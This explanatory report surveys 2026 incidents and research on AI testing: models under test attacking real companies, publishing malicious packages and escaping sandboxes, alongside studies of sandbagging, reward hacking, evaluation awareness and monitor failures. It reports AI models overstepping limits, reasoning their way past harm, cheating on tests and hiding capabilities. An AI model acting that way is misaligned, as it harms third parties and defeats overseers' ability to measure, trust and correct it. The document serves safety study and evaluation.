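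Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after concluding that its target was real. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant transcripts. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

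Meta's case became public in the first week of August. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Meta's chief executive about the incident, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to The News, Irregular said that the fault was the one Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

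Frontier Security, an American research firm, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped when the firm tested it in AISI's free sandbox software. The model did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Kimi K3 is publicly available, so people other than a developer's test staff can run it.

OpenAI disclosed some additional, smaller cases on 28 July. During the Hugging Face attack, its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services, and in other tests they had entered a few more accounts. OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as that attack.

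### Badly configured tests, or models that overstep

These incidents can be seen as a run of accidents in testing. The testers had turned off the usual filters and asked the models to break into systems. Some of the tasks had no solution, and Claude's instructions were wrong about internet access. The four Anthropic incidents and the one at Meta all involved Irregular's test environments, so there were fewer separate mistakes than incidents. In July Anthropic took roughly this view of its own cases, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. Both companies also found that the safeguards on their products would have prevented much of the behaviour.

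The less comfortable view is that capable models overstep their limits whenever a task is hard enough, and that these tests merely gave them the opportunity. OpenAI's incident is the best evidence for this view, because the agents opened an internet connection after the company had closed theirs. The behaviour started in May, outside any hacking test, when the agents were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database. OpenAI had trained for persistence, one of the three factors in its rare combination, and the benchmark's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible.

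AISI's findings support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In some of its runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake doesn't explain all the misconduct, because in other runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic has since changed its explanation of its own cases. It had relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning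 means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness means being willing to keep trying even when that could do harm.

The models did not always behave this way. In AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs contained none of these actions. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by breaking the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet, but 30% is still a high rate for severely harmful actions. The internal research model that stopped on its own is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appeared, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran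 the episode.

The two explanations are compatible. A configuration mistake explains how an action reached a real victim, and a model's tendencies explain why the model took that action. A closed connection would probably have been enough for Anthropic and Meta, but it was not enough for OpenAI. Anyone who blames only the configuration will fix it and expect the problem to disappear, which is roughly what OpenAI did between 5 and 7 July. The evidence best fits a narrower version of the uncomfortable view, in which some models overstep fairly often when they run into obstacles in a task, and do so more when given longer to work.

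Tests meant to find that tendency had largely missed it. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the rules. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

### Prevention, detection and response

Some of these incidents would have been much easier to prevent than others. For Irregular's environments, someone needed to check that machines described as offline really were, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have helped. OpenAI had a harder problem because its agents found flaws that neither the company nor the maker of the package store knew about. OpenAI had also given many separate runs the same credentials for the store, which made it easier for agents in different runs to find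 one another.

Once prevention had failed, the time it took for anyone to notice varied from almost none to about seven months.

| What happened | When it began | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet | 26 May | An OpenAI team, in late May |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, on 20 July |
| Agents in AISI's test targeted real people | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring, on 28 July |
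| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| An early Opus 4.6 attacked a real target | January | Anthropic, in August |

Victims did not reliably raise the alarm. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing. At AISI, the alert came from general network security because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

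OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight about a known attack, and Anthropic's experience suggests some caution. One set of Anthropic's new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything around it was simulated misled them too. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught behaviour of this kind.

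OpenAI's failure in June, however, was in its response, and better detection would not have prevented it. By the 27th its staff had received an alert, traced it to the right test, and learned that agents were using the package store to communicate. A team had seen related behaviour a month earlier, but nothing ensured that its observation reached the people who would later have to decide whether to stop a run. When the store collapsed in July, the responders treated the problem as a break-in to one service and repaired that service.

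Under rules OpenAI has since written, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm was genuine, so under these rules staff would have been expected to stop the run if someone had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for serious cases.

OpenAI took time to stop the agents even after it understood what they had done. It began halting the tests on 19 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of internal models, and on 29 July shut down one more version it had overlooked. AISI, which had far fewer agents to stop, ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. OpenAI is now building a tool that will let responders halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

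## Whether tests reveal what a model can do

Even when a sandbox contains a model, testers can misjudge what it can do. An agent that repairs a program in a fair test has shown that it can do so, but a low score is harder to interpret because bad instructions, poor tools, too little computing time or a model that holds back can all cause one.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where a "reasonable" prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.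 This definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

Let *C* be the best score a model could reach on a test with the best prompts, tools and training that anyone could give it, and let *S* be the score the testers measured. Leaving aside luck and cheating,

*S* ≤ *C*

so a capability test gives a lower bound. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of *T*. If *S* reaches *T*, then *C* does too, and the testers have their answer. If *S* falls short, nothing follows about *C* until the testers can say how large the gap between the two might be. If they have good reason to think that it is at most *m*, they can conclude that the model is below the threshold whenever

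*S* + *m* < *T*

Here *m* is the safety margin. With a threshold of 60 points and a margin of 15, a developer can clear a model that scores 40 but must treat one that scores 50 as dangerous. Anthropic in effect applied this rule when it treated Opus 5 as CB-1.

Choosing *m* is difficult. METR calculated a margin in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It used the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR put the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. To estimate how far OpenAI's models might advance by the following April, it projected past growth forward many times from resampled data and allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results, 13 hours 25 minutes,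 as the worst case. METR then adopted a more cautious bound of 20 hours, which it still considered too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

That margin covered future progress and assumed no sudden breakthrough. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The central estimate was close to a figure from the pessimistic end of METR's November projection. That projection was about OpenAI's models, so the new estimate doesn't refute it, but it does show how fast a margin can disappear.

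### How elicitation moves a score

Testers use elicitation to try to narrow the gap between *S* and *C*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its usual procedure. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and looks for failures unrelated to ability. It also chooses a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set of tasks.

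The wording of a prompt is the easiest thing to change, and it can affect a model's answers in ways that are hard to predict. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

The choice of scaffold made a large difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, but at less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tasks were not identical. Still, a tester who had used only OpenAI's scaffold would have reported a horizon at most a little over a third as long. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a somewhat different style of work.

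Computing time mattered less in this case. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, its highest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond five million. Faulty tasks had a larger effect. When METR excluded seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR cautions that this correction is biased upwards because it had looked for faults only in tasks the model failed.

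Whether a model "can" do a task depends on how reliably it must succeed. METR normally runs each task six times. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. Someone misusing a model who can check the results and try again needs only one success, so 14 is the relevant number for that kind of misuse. Four is closer to the relevant number for an agent that has to complete a long operation unaided.

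The most powerful step is fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of the task being tested. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because if the score rises, the model may already have had the ability or may have just learned it. Greenblatt and colleagues add that fine-tuning does not show what a model would gain from better tools, or from a training run large enough to teach it new skills.

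### Models that hold back

Better prompts and tools may not reveal a model's abilities if it is sandbagging. Even if the model isn't scheming, a company could train it to hide abilities from auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident if it tried to remove a dangerous ability but only concealed it.

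Researchers cannot easily study models that naturally perform below their ability, because they don't know what those models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They used the password to confirm that the ability was there, then tried to recover it without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one locked ability often unlocked others, even some locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could grade answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided those demonstrations were not too poor. Fine-tuning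 on demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used, which is a problem for testing models whose hidden abilities exceed what any person can demonstrate.

These experimenters knew their models were hiding something. AISI and its partners removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, underperforming on some tests unless given a password. The other three were benign, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. These investigators, the blue team, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, their confidence that a model was sandbagging had to be at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each benign model.

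In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance.

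Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a release decision, because a developer mainly needs to know how capable the model is, and a benign model that improves after one example was also more capable than it first appeared.

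More troublingly, training the models on other tasks, where they were not sandbagging, failed to restore the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others. If the later result is the better guide, testers need a correct demonstration of the specific ability they are worried about. Neither study establishes how common real sandbagging would be or how easily it could be detected. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and built both sandbagging models from the same base model. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

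Work in 2026 has produced better tools for recovering capabilities that models hide. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjust a model's internal activity to match its activity when it answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models, they recovered between 94 and 101% of the hidden performance without retraining. But recovery can now fail in a new way, because the adjustment that works depends on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused the sandbagging, and testers who don't know the cause may not know which adjustment to make. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) targets small components inside the model and reports little effect on accuracy when the model answers honestly. If that result holds up, the method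 could reduce the false alarms that defeated the blue team.

Developers use reinforcement learning to bring out dangerous abilities before release, but this can fail if the model avoids the actions that would succeed. In one common method, the model tries a task several times, and training reinforces each attempt in proportion to *r* − *r̄*, its reward minus the average reward for the group. If all the attempts are equally bad, this difference is always zero and the model learns nothing. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the successful actions on certain biosecurity and AI-research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to recover the abilities, although the models still did well on related tasks.

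Jang and colleagues could detect these models with monitors or by adding noise to their parameters, and fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly restored what was missing. They also found that current leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back in this way if they know enough about their training. Those models mostly lack the inclination to act on such reasoning, which is less reassuring than if they lacked the ability.

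Evaluators of real models have less evidence to work with. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An automated monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial flagged seven runs, and human reviewers dismissed all seven. METR also relied, without verification, on OpenAI's assurance that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR thought significant sandbagging was unlikely but called its evidence weak.

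### Scores inflated by cheating

Reward hacking, which METR calls cheating, can also raise a model's score *S* above its ability *C*, in which case *S* is no longer a lower bound on *C*.

A monitor flagged 27 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, but METR would have reached the same conclusion either way.

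In June 2026 METR attempted the same measurement on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with that type of scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
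|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The standard method scores a cheated run as a failure, which assumes that the model could not do a task it may never have honestly attempted. This gives a lower bound if METR catches all the cheating, but the true figure could be far higher. Scoring the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheated runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Cheating is also evidence of ability, since finding a flaw in the test software takes skill that is relevant to assessing how well the model can hack.

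METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI suggested that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. That judgement is reasonable, but it is based mostly on evidence other than the test. It also assumes that the trend will continue, which is something evaluators would like a test to check.

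### Tests that are too easy

A test gives little information about the upper limit of a model that passes nearly all of it. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound, which it said would require more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on trends and some information from Anthropic, and it had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research.

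By September, external assessment relied even less on independent testing. METR ran only a small number of its own tests on Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

METR has since built harder tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research. The tests also included tasks that call for judgement, on which models did less well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

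### When a failure is good evidence

Defenders of capability testing can accept most of this and still argue that some "cannot do X" conclusions are sound, because testers don't need to know *C* exactly. If a model falls far short of the threshold even after skilled testers have removed its refusals, given it good tools and trained it on the task, the gap between its measured and true ability would have to be implausibly large for it to be over the threshold. The conclusion is stronger if the testers can see why the model fails and the same weakness persists from one model to the next.

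Anthropic decided in September that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It had already found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff. METR was more guarded about the newer Mythos 5.2, writing that it was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

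By contrast, tests on software tasks with checkable answers now offer little of this reassurance. Testers can elicit ability well on these tasks, because they can grade attempts automatically and supply correct demonstrations, but models now pass most of the tests they can devise. The remaining failures are mostly on open-ended work that depends on judgement, where elicitation is weakest because good demonstrations are scarce and graders disagree about what counts as success. Taylor and colleagues used only tests with clear right answers and expect sandbagging to be harder to detect elsewhere. A finding that a model cannot invent a weapon or direct a research programme therefore needs a wider margin for error than earlier findings that models could not repair code.

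When today's models fail a capability test, inability is still a more likely explanation than deliberate underperformance. Testers keep finding models that cheat to raise their scores, and a model that does this on a test is very unlikely to be trying to look weak on it. But this is evidence only about the tests on which the cheating occurred. The models that Jang and colleagues trained did well on some tasks while concealing their ability on others, so a model that cheats on a programming benchmark could still hold back on a test of weapons knowledge.

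## Testing conduct when a model can tell it is being tested

A model that can break into a computer network may never do so unless asked. Capability tests cannot show whether it would do so unasked, so developers also run propensity evaluations. Testers write a scenario that gives the model a task, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a shortcut its instructions forbid. They run the model through the scenario many times and count how often it takes the opportunity.

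Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of this kind in summer 2026 on models from six developers to look for serious misconduct by agents. It cited as a real-world warning sign an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected from it.

Testers usually invent these opportunities. With Petri, an open-source testing tool, a second AI model simulates the tested model's environment. It writes the replies to the tested model's commands, and the commands never actually run.

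The count is useful only if the model would act the same way for a real user. A model that recognises a test of its conduct can pass by behaving well until the test is over, whereas a model that recognises a capability test can still do its best and probably will, unless it is sandbagging. UK AISI calls finding out whether models will misbehave when given the chance "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

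A model under test may suspect that the people and systems around it are simulated, or that somebody is checking its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, distinguishes these two suspicions, which can distort the result in opposite directions. A model that suspects a simulation may misbehave more than it would in real use, because nothing seems to be at stake, while one that suspects its conduct is being checked may misbehave less. An agent in a hacking exercise usually knows that it is being tested, but it may think the test is only of its skill.

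### How well models recognise tests

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Tests were easier for both people and models to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

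Those models are now several generations old. They were also asked the question directly, so their answers don't show that they would have considered it unprompted during a task.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no glaring misalignment, but the model so often volunteered that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, though a less careful tester could have recorded the same runs as a pass.

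Making the test environment more convincing is difficult because small details give it away. In April 2026 UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, according to *Updates on AISI's work*.

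### A worked example

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests. It recognises 80% of tests, and it mistakes 5% of real use for a test. Testers see misbehaviour only among the fifth of tests that the model fails to recognise:

0.20 × 5% = 1%

Users are exposed to it in all real cases except the few that the model mistakes for tests:

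0.95 × 5% = 4.75%

The model misbehaves almost five times as often in use as under test. More generally, suppose a model misbehaves at rate *p* in cases it thinks are real, recognises a share *r* of tests, and mistakes a share *f* of real use for a test. Its rate of misbehaviour is then *p*(1 − *r*) in testing and *p*(1 − *f*) in use.

A tester who knew *r* could correct for it. Dividing the observed 1% by 0.20 gives the true 5%. But *r* is hard to measure. When AISI ran Mythos 5 through a set of simulated hacking exercises, the model mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the testers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. Using 2% for *r* barely changes the observed rate, while using 45% multiplies it by about 1.8. If a model recognises every test, the testers see no misbehaviour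 and can't calculate the true rate.

The same arithmetic makes progress hard to judge. If the developer trains a successor that has the same tendencies but recognises 96% of tests, the rate measured in testing falls by four-fifths, to 0.2%. The developer could report this in good faith as an improvement in alignment, even though users would notice no difference.

The example makes the extreme assumption that the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises. If it misbehaved half as often when it believed it was being tested as when it believed the case was real, the misbehaviour rate would be 3% in testing and about 4.9% in use, a much smaller gap. A model may also behave worse when it suspects a simulation, which is one possible reading of the four Claude incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

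### Experiments that change what a model suspects

Researchers can measure how recognizing a test affects a model's conduct by changing only its suspicion that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this through the models' written reasoning in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that awareness of being tested made covert rule-breaking less common and unawareness made it more common.

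Other experiments work inside the model. While a language model runs, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers record this activity on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, then take the difference between the two averages:

*v* = average *h* on test-like prompts − average *h* on real-looking prompts

Researchers then subtract some multiple of *v* from the model's internal activity while it works on a test, a method called activation steering. If *v* represents the model's sense of being tested, the model should then act as it would in real use.

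Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, checked the method on a model they had trained to add type hints (optional labels in computer code) during tests but not in real use. This harmless habit represented good behaviour that a model shows only when tested. Steering made the model write code as it did in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to treat as proof of a test. The researchers had computed *v* from the model as it was before this training. This is encouraging because a developer may have an early version of a model that has not yet learned to behave differently under test.

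Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. When the company suppressed internal signs that the model had recognised a test, misbehaviour rose moderately in some cases, according to the model's system card.

A rise in misbehavior like that is hard to interpret. Suppressing the model's sense that a situation is staged might also suppress its ordinary wariness of suspicious requests, in which case it would misbehave more for reasons unrelated to testing. If its conduct stays the same, the model may be well behaved, or *v* may not have suppressed all of its awareness of being tested. Hua and colleagues could tell these explanations apart because they had built the habit into the model themselves, an advantage nobody has with a model about to go on sale.

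### The UK replays

In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas". An obvious explanation is that it thought they were part of the exercise and would have left them alone had it known they were real. In August the institute's researchers were still unsure how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's replays, published in October, tested this explanation directly.

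On a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its commands. They also asked it direct questions about what it was doing. They ran each model 225 times, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

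With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. The clarifications should have made that instruction unnecessary, but they had no effect on how often the model attacked.

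Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would have said that a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the mismatch between answer and conduct depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and at most slight in the others. Even so, the finding casts doubt on any test that consists of asking a model what it thinks is right.

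Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification. In one, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool. In another, it concluded that the whole environment must be artificial because the clock showed 2026, although Mythos 5 was released in June 2026. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and it matches the biased reasoning that Anthropic had already found in its own incidents. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this.

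If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, a model's statements about being in a simulation explain less of its misconduct than they appear to. Testers have had some reason to discount misconduct when a model writes that nothing around it is real, but the researchers recommend still treating it as important evidence of misalignment. They point out that OpenAI's September 2026 system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic.

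### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July incident was a one-off. Each had a permitted target, but the model could attack outsiders instead. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
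|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

When Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic reported that its behaviour in tests was roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The two models' scores differed widely in AISI's exercises, though Opus 4.8 might have scored higher if it had not so often run out of room to continue. The difference between Anthropic's results and AISI's does not necessarily mean that a model recognised it was being tested, since Anthropic has admitted that it had no exercise of this kind at the time.

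Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a zero in the table, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack on an outsider. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, but mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies could get further. The results for the OpenAI models in the table fit that pattern, since attacks became more frequent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra.

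GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested the model before its public release, in full simulation and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. In 89% of runs, the model's reasoning correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. The model might behave better on the real internet, but its instructions prohibited the supply-chain attacks whether or not the targets existed.

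Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and they attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because a growing ability to spot such tests could also explain it. After reading the replays, they think greater awareness of being tested may also account for part of Opus 5.5's good conduct in them.

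Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day, examining the nine July runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. Anthropic and AISI had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the model to have engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty.

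According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested but disagreed about whether the later improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. The article slightly overstates AISI's position, since AISI's researchers say only that they can't tell which explanation is right.

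The stated reasons in the table give some support to the training explanation, because the newer Claude models mostly wrote that attacking outsiders was out of scope or harmful. But a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might write the same thing. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions far more often in Anthropic's own rule-breaking exercise than in AISI's. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but near-zero rates in one kind of scenario clearly do not carry over to all others. Suppressing Opus 5.5's internal awareness of being tested and rerunning AISI's exercises would be a more direct way to settle the question, though the difficulties with steering would still apply.

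### Remedies and their limits

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, lists research priorities for AI safety. One of its most urgent priorities is developing evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real usage. A developer takes a record of an earlier model's work, cuts it off partway and lets the new model continue. The new model works with the untidy files and half-explained requests of actual users, which invented scenarios rarely reproduce well. OpenAI did a version of this for GPT-6.1 Sol, simulating internal traffic from its programming tool, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour.

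This lowers *r*, but it has drawbacks. Developers need permission to use people's data, and outside testers seldom have any. Testers cannot rerun an agent's commands on a customer's live systems, so they have to simulate the replies, and a capable model may notice. Past usage also contains only the situations that users have already put a model in. If a dangerous opportunity has never come up, testers have to add it by hand, and the addition is likely to look staged.

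Developers could instead try to raise *f* by making real use look more like a test. If the model in the worked example mistook half of real use for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in real use would fall from 4.75% to 2.5%. This works only for a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being watched. Mythos 5 attacked people while insisting that they were simulated, so vaguely hinting to a model like that that its situation might not be real could do harm.

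Testers can inspect a model's internal activations to detect suspicion that it does not write down. The recordings that researchers use for steering can also serve as a detector, which would let testers estimate *r* better or set aside the runs in which the model seemed suspicious. But training a detector requires labelled examples, and testers have no sure way of labelling what a model privately suspects. Setting runs aside also leaves less evidence, and might leave none for a model that recognises nearly every test. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers do not have.

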